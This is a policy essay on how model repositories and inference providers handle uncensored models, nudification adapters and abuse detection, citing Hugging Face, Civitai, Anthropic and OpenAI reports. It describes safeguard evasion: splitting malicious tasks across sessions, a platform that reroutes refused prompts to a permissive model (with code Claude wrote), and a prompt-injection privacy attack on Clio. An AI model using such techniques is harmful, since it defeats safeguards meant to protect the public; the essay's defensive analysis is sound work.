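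A repository could refuse a model because of what it can do, what it was made for, or how the uploader advertises it. All three are reasons to refuse a model that was trained to write ransomware, writes it well, and is offered to criminals, but they conflict on most of the models people argue about.

### Capability, purpose and advertising

| Example | Remove for capability? | Remove for purpose? | Remove for advertising? |
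|---|---|---|---|
| General model with its refusals removed | Only if the original is dangerous too | Unclear | No, unless the page promises harm |
| Security-testing model | Yes, if it works well | Unclear | Depends on the wording |
| Attack model with a neutral description | Yes, if it works well | Yes, if the repository can show the purpose | No |
| Image model of a real person | No, since many image models can be adapted to do the same | Yes, if the person did not consent | Only if the page hints at sexual use |

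A general-purpose model modified to stop refusing requests can write exploits about as well as the original, so a repository that removed it for its hacking skill would have to explain why it still distributed the original. The best explanation is that the original refuses some requests and most people won't retrain it to remove those refusals. But a small model that can barely program may also have lost its refusals, and removing it would protect nobody. A capability rule should therefore consider both skill and compliance, as Dombrowski and colleagues do when they calculate effective dangerous capability.

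The purpose of a model whose refusals have been removed is hard to determine. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine." That description is fair, because the model will answer both a student doing chemistry homework and someone planning a poisoning.

Models for security testing are even harder to judge. Companies pay testers to break into their systems, and a tester needs a model with the same skills as a criminal's. The tester has permission, but the repository can't tell that from the model file. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, assumes good intentions and allows material that serves both attack and defence, though it may restrict a project in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This policy works tolerably for programs because investigators can find an attacker's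 program on a victim's computer. A model usually leaves no such trace, so a repository that waits for proof of abuse may never get it.

A rule based only on how a model is advertised is the easiest to apply and to evade. An uploader can delete the word "ransomware" from the page and upload the same file again as a coding assistant. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found a similar loophole at Civitai, a repository for image models. Civitai's policy prohibited sexualised pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models for making them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest example pictures. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of the 34,439 "celebrity" models "sexy" but only 77 "nude."

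The purpose of a model of a real person is often clear from the file itself. Most such models are adapters, small files that change what a larger image model produces, and an adapter trained on pictures of one woman has little use except to depict her. The repository can refuse the file unless the uploader has evidence that she agreed, without having to prove that someone will use it to make sexual images. This would also block some harmless parodies, which seems acceptable when the same file can produce pornography.

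A model's purpose is probably the best main ground for removing it. Advertising a model for a harmful use should count as evidence of a bad purpose, but a repository shouldn't assume a model's purpose is good because its description is neutral. GitHub takes roughly this approach to tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, looking at a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links. A model repository could also look at the uploader's other models and any training data they have published. Capability alone should justify removal only when the possible harm is extreme, such as help with a biological weapon, and the model adds to what people can already download.

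### Hugging Face's record in 2026

Hugging Face's content policy restricts models on more than one ground. It prohibits models "designed to" disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, which is a test of purpose. For pictures of people, the test is consent. A stricter clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, comes close to a test of capability by requiring uploaders to minimise the risk that content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, so the policy lets it remove almost anything it considers dangerous.

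In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a version dated 10 April 2025, and it had detected no change by October. The controversies of 2026 were therefore mostly about enforcement.

In June, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had uploaded more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. Their purpose was clear from the file names, which showed that they were meant for an image model people mainly use for pornography. None had an age check. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after investigations in 2025, but most of the uploaders Transformer had identified then still seemed to have accounts.

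The following month, the research group AI Forensics examined Spaces, small applications that let visitors run models in a web browser. Hugging Face runs many of these on its own machines, so it has more control over them than over a downloaded model. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that only 3% of the audited Spaces checked the pictures they produced, and none checked users' requests. Seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman in a test picture after a single plain request.

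Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up image-editing Spaces that returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded 1,081 requests in a week. The demand for sexual images was clearly substantial. About 73% of the requests were sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a minor. They call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but the true share could be lower, since people blocked by other services may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar one.

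In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools and how many it had removed. According to the letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but said it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A universal filter may well be difficult to build, because each Space runs its own code. But most of the few Spaces that had a check used a ready-made one, so Hugging Face could at least require popular image editors to use one.

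Uncensored language models are a larger and less clear-cut group. Stokel-Walker's July count of more than 6,500 relied on tags. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a wider search that used 55 search terms and the pages of 15 prolific uploaders, then sorted the results with an AI model. The search found 12,360 Hugging Face project pages connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed copies and the rest held merged models or harmful datasets. The number of project pages therefore greatly overstates the number of distinct models, though a moderator would still have to find all of those pages.

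In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, and that other uploaders openly marketed models for cyberattacks. According to one model's page, the model had produced working ransomware in tests.

Hugging Face may be acting on cases as they come to its attention. That seems likelier than a rule of removing models made for attacks and keeping general ones that merely lack refusals. Such a rule would explain why the uploader's other version stayed, but not why models marketed for attacks did. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about the difference. If it published a short reason for each removal, uploaders would know the rule and outsiders could check whether the company applied it evenly.

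404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case of uneven enforcement, in which the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would remain open to models from every developer, but this doesn't settle which derivatives it will keep. In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half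 of 2027.

### Who needs a ready-made uncensored model

People who want repositories to keep uncensored models point out that researchers use them to study how refusals work and to measure what a model could do for an attacker. They add that ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and that security professionals need help with malicious material. In the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann is close to these users but has an interest in the answer, and the report gives no figures.

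The July break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders. It is weaker evidence that repositories should store uncensored derivatives, because the company's staff solved the problem with GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model. If a repository removed every uncensored derivative, defenders could still use GLM-5.2.

The case against mass distribution is that it gives the models to people who couldn't or wouldn't remove the refusals themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys." He accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals on their own, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. Stokel-Walker reports that Woodward also considers the models useful to security professionals, while Catherine Flick, a professor of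 ethics and games technology, thinks their benefits don't justify the risks.

Research teams that study refusals can usually remove them from a model, and so can capable criminal groups. Models with refusals already removed mainly help people who lack the skill, time or hardware to do it themselves, including small security firms, hobbyists and petty criminals. Nobody knows what share of users each group makes up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. On any plausible estimate, most of those downloads were not for crime, but the count includes repeated and automatic downloads and doesn't show why people downloaded the models.

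The average is also misleading because some models are downloaded far more than others. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. Moderators could therefore start with a few popular models instead of reviewing thousands.

Some people may use an uncensored model without looking for one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 GitHub projects that include, recommend or default to one. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn." As a compromise, he reportedly favours research into ways to customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. A security firm might then get a model that analyses malicious code but still refuses to help with a poison. For an open-weight model, this would mainly help honest users, since others could remove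 the remaining refusals.

### Measures short of removal

How well a gated download works depends on who controls the gate. On Hugging Face, the uploader usually sets the conditions, which works when a developer such as Meta wants to know who has its model but works badly when the uploader wants as many users as possible. The surviving GLM-5.3 derivative from the October case had a gate, but the only requirement Stokel-Walker reports is that users had to accept conditions. For a dangerous model, the repository should run the gate itself, check identities, and ask what the user intends to do. It would also have to gate the compressed copies, or people would download those instead.

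Warnings require much less of users. According to a Hugging Face guide, a page tagged "not for all audiences" shows a pop-up that visitors can dismiss with one click or turn off permanently in their settings. The warning may help people avoid unwanted images, but it won't deter those looking for them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the tag on 16.5% of uncensored language models and treated it as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged them for violating its policy. But the guide describes the tag as a content warning, so the figure isn't a good measure of enforcement.

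Repositories can also hide a model from search results and rankings while keeping it available to people who have the address. Hugging Face calls this "unranking" in a policy provision quoted by ConductAtlas. It suits general uncensored models fairly well, because researchers can share a link while casual visitors are less likely to find the model. It does not stop applications that already download the model by name, and it is too weak for models that generate nude images of real people.

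Limits on repeat uploaders could have a large effect. On Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models. Of these users, 1,397 uploaded only one each, so the other 1,407 uploaded about 96% of the models. One user uploaded 975. Suspending people after a second or third violation would therefore stop the users responsible for most of these models, at least until they opened new accounts. Repositories could slow their return by limiting uploads from new accounts and by reviewing a user's other uploads whenever they remove one of that user's models.

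Reports about real people and dangerous capabilities should go privately to moderators. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report about a repository opens a public discussion. That is useful for a broken file or a licensing dispute, but when someone reports a tool for making nude pictures of them, a public discussion risks drawing more attention to the tool and gives others notice to save a copy before it is removed.

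### Tracing derivatives to their source

Developers often attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on harassment or weapons work. Honest companies need these conditions to know what they may do, and a repository can cite them as grounds for removing a derivative. But the conditions help only if someone can tell that they apply to a given model.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested this on 2.14 million model pages collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. They started with 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and followed 133,812 derivatives through up to ten steps of modification, such as fine-tuning or compression. At each step they checked whether the derivative's public licence information still showed a restriction.

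The share that did fell by half every 1.31 steps. If the share at one step is R, the fitted share h steps later is

R × 2^(−h / 1.31).

Each step removes about 41% of what was left, so only about a fifth remains after three steps. The weights pass automatically from one model to the next, but the licence information is lost unless each uploader copies it.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public evidence was enough to judge whether a restriction applied. It was for all the original models, by construction, but for only 38% of derivatives one step away. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20% there. That cut-off is arbitrary, but a 10% cut-off gives the same horizon and a 30% cut-off moves it only to step six.

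The loss of records at the first modification probably matters more than the horizon at the seventh. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that only 7% of downloads go to models modified two or more times. Most users therefore never come near the seventh modification, but many use models modified once, whose records are already poor.

A repository could fill in a derivative model's missing licence information from its parent. When Xu and colleagues modelled this, it moved the horizon only if enforcement was nearly complete, because some families of models have no ancestor with stated terms to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms, including for those families, helped even with moderate enforcement. They found no similar collapse among Python software packages, which suggests that an open system can keep better records. The comparison is rough, since they measured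 the strictness of software licences rather than ethical restrictions.

People can make false declarations and ignore restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes stronger documentation and legal terms, but acknowledges that these also need technical detection and enforcement. Repositories can compare models' weights using the methods Casper and colleagues describe for reconstructing a model's ancestry. Comparing each new upload with the models the repository has already removed would catch some copies that have a new name and an innocent description, and would take much less computation than comparing every pair among three million models.

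### What removal achieves once copies exist

By the end of 2024, people had downloaded Civitai's models of celebrities almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 downloads per model. In a smaller sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women. After a repository deletes a model, anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

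In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models, and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

That is roughly 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai a few months earlier. The two counts used different definitions, and people may have saved other models privately or moved them to other sites, so the remaining 85% did not necessarily disappear. Still, the ban ended open distribution on the site that had hosted most of these models, and a model of a particular person would have been harder to find. The advance notice made the archiving easier. A repository removing abusive models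 should disable downloads first and let uploaders appeal afterwards.

People can also recreate a deleted model. Hawkins and colleagues found instructions for training an adapter on consumer hardware in about 15 minutes, from as few as 20 pictures. Removal therefore can't protect a victim from a determined individual, but it can stop hundreds of others from getting the same tool with one click.

Blocking a model at upload is better than removing it later, because no one has downloaded it from the site yet. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic pictures of minors, but they relied mostly on names, tags and descriptions, so they could have missed disguised ones. Civitai was much more tolerant of models depicting adults at the time,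 and the study found tens of thousands of them.

Repositories could make removal last longer by sharing digital fingerprints of the files they ban. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have the same one. With shared fingerprints, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies of the models Civitai banned. Changing or compressing a file changes its fingerprint, so uploaders could easily evade this check unless the repositories also compared weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access without other measures moves the problem to less visible places. That is a good reason for repositories to keep ordinary open-weight models available, but it is a weak reason to keep tools that undress real people, because the victims gain little from knowing where the tools are.

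## How a host can find patterns of abuse

A repository has to judge a model before anyone uses it, while an inference provider can see how people use it. But nobody can read all the requests from a million accounts, and the most worrying users' requests often look ordinary. Providers therefore look for abuse patterns, which are sets of signals across requests, accounts or time that together suggest harmful use.

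Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their own closed models. A company that serves open-weight models could do much of the same work, but would find it harder. When a closed model refuses a request, the refusal alerts the abuse team. A customer of an open-weight host may be running a derivative that never refuses anything, so the host needs its own filter to flag such requests.

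### Why single requests look harmless

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager's requests for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches resembled ordinary office work. Other documents Claude helped write, including briefings that openly discussed evading European trade controls, made the purpose clear.

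Users can also get around a model's refusals by dividing a task into small pieces. An Iranian operator used free accounts to build phishing pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the job into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Sometimes a whole conversation looks innocent. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. The studio committed fraud by advertising that users would talk with real people, and no single conversation revealed this.

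In other cases, no individual user breaks a rule. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a large group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was acceptable, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam.

Looking at an account's history also protects honest customers. A request to analyse malicious code looks alarming on its own, but much less so from a customer who has spent a year writing security reports for the same few clients.

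### From a threat model to a decision

An abuse team starts with a threat model, which is a short description of who might misuse the service, what they want and what traces they would leave. "Cybercrime" is too broad to search for, but if the threat model is "a small group uses our coding model to build fake bank login pages", the team can look for many imitations of bank websites, in several languages, from new accounts that share a payment card.

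The team then chooses signals. Almost every signal has an innocent explanation, which is why it takes several to make a pattern.

| Signal | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of rewordings of one blocked request | Someone is searching for a version that gets through | A researcher is testing refusals, or a program is retrying automatically |
| The same long prompt from many accounts | One operator runs them all | The prompt is a popular template |
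| A sudden change in an account's volume and subject | Someone has stolen the customer's key | The customer has launched a new product |
| Many accounts using one internet address | An account farm | An office or a privacy service |
| One account sending traffic for hundreds of people | Unauthorised resale | An ordinary app with many users |

Software scores accounts on these signals and flags the highest-scoring ones. The threshold for flagging should depend on the possible harm. A provider can accept missing some spam, but it should investigate possible work on a dangerous pathogen on much weaker evidence.

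Next, because one person can use many accounts, analysts try to link the flagged account to others through payments, login addresses, shared prompts or timing. Anthropic found that one account logged in through the same internet proxies as a group of accounts the company had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Routers can also hide many users behind one account, since an inference provider may see only the router as its customer.

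Links between accounts can also mislead. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Linked accounts probably belong together, but the host still has to find out what each one did.

A human investigator reads a limited number of conversations and looks for innocent as well as guilty explanations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic allows only a small number of authorised staff to do this, and doesn't act automatically on the groups its analysis software finds. The investigator should record why they opened each conversation, so that someone else can check whether the intrusion was justified.

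If the evidence supports the suspicion, the provider can block certain requests, limit or close the account, or ask for proof of identity. It can also stop running a customer's modified version of a model and report serious threats to the authorities. Closing linked accounts one at a time shows the people running them what the provider has noticed, but waiting to find them all lets the harm continue. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against the whole group. But when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

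People who lose access need a way to appeal, preferably to someone who didn't make the first decision. The provider should give at least a general reason for the decision so that an honest customer can respond to it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found little public information about whether AI developers justify such decisions or allow appeals.

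Finally, the team improves the filter, using confirmed cases to catch more abuse and successful appeals to reduce false alarms. For example, Anthropic introduced new filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development after its investigations of weapons work.

### Why a good filter produces mostly false alerts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Because malicious accounts are so rare, even a small error rate among the other accounts produces far more false alerts than true ones.

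Reviewing every alert at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one analyst. The provider therefore adds a second check that keeps 90% of the true alerts and 0.5% of the false ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 86 true alerts and 50 false ones remain, and reviewing them takes 34 hours.

It is a strong assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently. The first filter might flag professional security testers because they write about stolen passwords. If the second check is another AI model reading the same text, it may well make the same mistake. The table shows the results when the second check keeps more of the false alerts.

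| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 95 | 9,999 | 2,524 |
| Second check keeps 0.5% of false alerts | 86 | 50 | 34 |
| Second check keeps 10% of false alerts | 86 | 1,000 | 271 |
| Second check keeps 50% of false alerts | 86 | 5,000 | 1,271 |

A provider has to measure the second check's error rate on accounts that the first filter has flagged. An error rate of 0.5% among all customers is a poor guide to the rate among customers who already look suspicious, so testing on ordinary accounts could easily mislead the provider. It can also make the checks more independent by giving them different data, such as prompts for the first and payments, logins and timing for the second.

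The second check also discards nine or ten malicious accounts that the first filter had caught, so about 14 of the original 100 now go undetected. This is acceptable for spam. For biological weapons, the provider would do better to use a narrow first filter and have a person review everything it flags.

In practice, the host doesn't know that there are 100 malicious accounts or that the filter catches 95 of them. It can estimate the filter's catch rate by having colleagues or outside testers imitate abusers and counting how many are caught, although real abusers may behave differently. Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts is less informative, because only five of about 990,000 are malicious and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

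### Who does the work

An abuse team needs an investigator who knows how criminal groups operate, an engineer who can build and test the filters, and someone who understands privacy law. It also needs specialists in the harms it is looking for, because a general investigator can recognise a fake bank page but probably can't judge whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. The team needs language skills too, since fraud and surveillance often target people who speak languages the provider's staff don't.

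Few small providers can employ a full staff of investigators, engineers, biologists and lawyers to look for abuse. A report for CAISI by Rao and colleagues, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, found that cost and a shortage of qualified staff were common obstacles to monitoring AI systems. A small provider could hire one investigator and one engineer, and keep a biologist and a lawyer on call. Several providers could also share specialists, since a single provider probably won't need a virologist every week.

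Hosts can also use existing tools, such as the fraud checks that payment companies sell and filters that are free to download, like Meta's Llama Guard. The market for AI monitoring tools is growing, but participants in the CAISI workshops asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial ones. Hosts could test these products together on a shared set of invented cases. Each host would still have to adjust the thresholds for its own customers, because a filter tuned for a chatbot may flag many users of a service for security companies.

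Investigators may spend their days reading about child abuse or torture, so even a small team needs enough people to take turns on the worst cases.

### What published investigations show

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten cases, including a probable job scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. In these cases, people mostly used AI for familiar kinds of fraud and propaganda.

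OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less foreign-sounding. Since anyone could have written a fluent, friendly message, the text itself becomes a weaker signal of abuse, and the team has to look at how many such messages an account produces, and for whom.

The reports also show that one company may see only a small part of an operation. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding people who used several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after a ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misuse seldom stays on one platform and usually also involves websites and social media accounts.

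Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biology. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. They show that an abuse team can uncover serious operations. But because the report includes only abuse that was caught, it can't show what share of all abuse the team finds.

Both companies also have an interest in reporting many disrupted operations, because a long list is good publicity for a company that sells monitored models. Outsiders can't examine the conversations, but some details are easier to check, such as the internet domains that Anthropic published for the dating apps.

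### A grant application for virus research

One of Anthropic's biological cases shows that an investigation can add to what a filter does, and that a ban may achieve little. In May 2026, the company's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants wanted to find mutations that strengthened the virus, build them into it, and select the most harmful versions in live animals.

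Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic became more concerned because the text suggested that the researchers were civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic opened an investigation even though the filter had blocked every exchange connected with the request. A company that relied on filters alone might have considered the matter closed.

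It found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform routed their traffic through machines in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. But its developers had also used Claude to build the platform, through other accounts that weren't covered by zero data retention. In those accounts, Anthropic could see that the developers regarded the researchers as customers annoyed by its filters, and that they had built a system to send refused prompts to a competitor's model.

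Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers still had access to Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers had also written a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

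The research also continued, and Anthropic later saw Claude help edit papers about it, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The company does not say that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and country. Withholding these details is fair to people who may be doing legitimate research, but it means readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement about the danger.

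The fallback system is probably the most important detail for hosts of open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't say whether the permissive models were open-weight, but an open-weight model without refusals would be an obvious choice. Its host might receive only the prompts that Claude had refused, without the grant application, the affiliation or the other traffic that made those prompts suspicious. A filter for dangerous biology could still catch some of the prompts, but the host would have much less evidence to investigate than Anthropic had.

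The other biological cases show the limits of using a customer's affiliation as a signal. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two cases involving toxins and venoms, its filter let most of the work through, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concludes that companies offering the most capable biology models need to store data and check who their users are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a service, but the cases do support the view that filters alone can't tell whether an expert's purpose is good or bad.

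### Finding groups without reading every conversation

Investigators need somewhere to start when they don't yet know what to look for. Clio, the tool that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, sorts large numbers of conversations into groups without anyone reading them first:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation in a sentence or so and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
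3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a description.
4. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

An analyst can then browse the groups and notice, for example, that hundreds of accounts are using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Simple text matching would have missed some of the networks Clio found, because their wording varied. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so even a small provider could afford to run a similar system regularly.

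Anthropic also used Clio to check its filters. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged job applications, harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider can learn a lot about its false alerts this way before customers complain.

The method finds behaviour that many conversations have in common, so it would probably miss a single person designing a weapon. It is also less private when Anthropic uses it for safety, because the company leaves out the fourth step and can trace a group back to individual accounts so that it can act against them. Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of staff.

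Even the more private version can leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public collection. They then tried to learn a target's illness by planting conversations that Clio would group with the target's. The planted text also contained instructions that made the summarising model reveal the text it was given. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases, and were almost always right when they reported one. Clio's check for private information failed to catch major leaks. The attack worked on fewer targets when the collection of conversations was larger.

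Such an attacker needs to see the resulting descriptions, so the attack matters little for an abuse team that keeps them internal. But Anthropic has begun to share them. In spring 2026, it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the combined data. Imperial College London audited the project's privacy, and its testers couldn't identify any users, according to Annamalai and colleagues, who object that the audit didn't consider whether a researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations before a study. They think only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy would be enough.

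If text in a conversation can make the summarising model reveal something, it might also make the model describe harmful work as harmless. The experiment didn't test this, but a provider should test it before relying on such summaries to find abuse.

### Zero data retention

All of these methods need data to analyse, so what a provider can do depends on what it keeps. Many business customers want zero data retention because they handle medical records, legal files or trade secrets. Anthropic left its zero-retention customers out of Clio's analysis, including the runs done for safety.

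| What the provider keeps | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after it has answered | Block a dangerous prompt or output as it passes | Recognise work divided between sessions |
| Metadata, such as accounts, times, volumes and addresses | Find linked accounts, resale and some stolen keys | Tell what people asked for |
| Metadata and a risk label for each request | Count warnings for an account over time | Check whether the labels were right |
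| Prompts and outputs for 30 days | Link sessions, investigate, and search again after learning of a new threat | See the whole of an operation that lasts for months |

Metadata is often enough to show that something is wrong. An account that sends thousands of requests around the clock, through an address used by a banned network, deserves attention whatever its requests contain. But the account could belong to a spammer or to a company translating its manuals, and the provider can't tell which without seeing some of the content. The provider could ask the customer, or include a term in the contract that lets it temporarily store an account's traffic when the metadata gives it good reason.

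A host that keeps only risk labels, not the requests themselves, could still find patterns of abuse. The labels would show that a customer had triggered 200 malware warnings in a week, even if each warning was too weak to justify blocking the request. But an investigator couldn't check the labels against the requests afterwards, and a customer who appealed would have no record to use as evidence.

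When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring business customers who use its most capable models to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange separately and then deleting it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts.

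According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses objected and declined to use the model, and the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its official tests because it didn't want to expose its secret questions. A thief can also steal stored conversations, or a court can demand them. In a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have deleted.

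Anthropic's answer is to let customers keep the 30 days of conversations in their own cloud storage. It planned to introduce this in stages from the autumn. Anthropic's software scans these conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to report only the type of activity to OpenAI, not the content. At the time of the comparison, neither company had explained how its software could read data that the company supposedly couldn't see.

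Sending the warnings to the customer makes sense when, for example, the customer is a bank and a hacker has an employee's password, but it doesn't help when the customer is misusing the model. In the chikungunya case, the warnings would have gone to whichever company held the zero-retention contract, and the result would have depended on whether that company was willing to look into them. A provider should therefore offer this arrangement only to customers it has checked, and should itself receive at least a general warning when the signs of misuse are serious.

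Prompt retention is harder to introduce for open-weight models. Customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 could not avoid Anthropic's retention rule by changing clouds, because Anthropic applies it wherever the model is available. But any company with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, so a provider that starts storing prompts may lose customers to one that doesn't. It could limit the loss by storing prompts only for the few models that would be most useful to an attacker. Amazon's Bedrock service already has the technical means to set retention by model. It lists the permitted retention settings for each model and blocks requests from customers who haven't chosen one.

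### What providers tell the public

Providers' public statements about storage are mostly easier to find than their statements about detection. Customers can learn what a company keeps from storage policies like those of DeepInfra and Hugging Face, but not how hard it looks for abuse, since a provider could store every prompt for a year without examining any of them.

The CAISI workshops suggest that some companies do little to look for abuse. Rao and colleagues list minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations among the gaps in current monitoring. One workshop participant said that many organisations weren't checking whether people used modified models to generate child sexual abuse material. This was an anonymous remark, not a survey, so it can't show how common the lack of checking is among inference providers in particular.

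A provider could give a much better account of its work without helping abusers. It could publish, once or twice a year, how many accounts its filters flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many it closed and for what kind of harm, and how many appeals succeeded. It could also say which customers and models its monitoring leaves out. A low number of closed accounts could still mean either little abuse or little effort to find it, but the number of reviews would help readers tell which.

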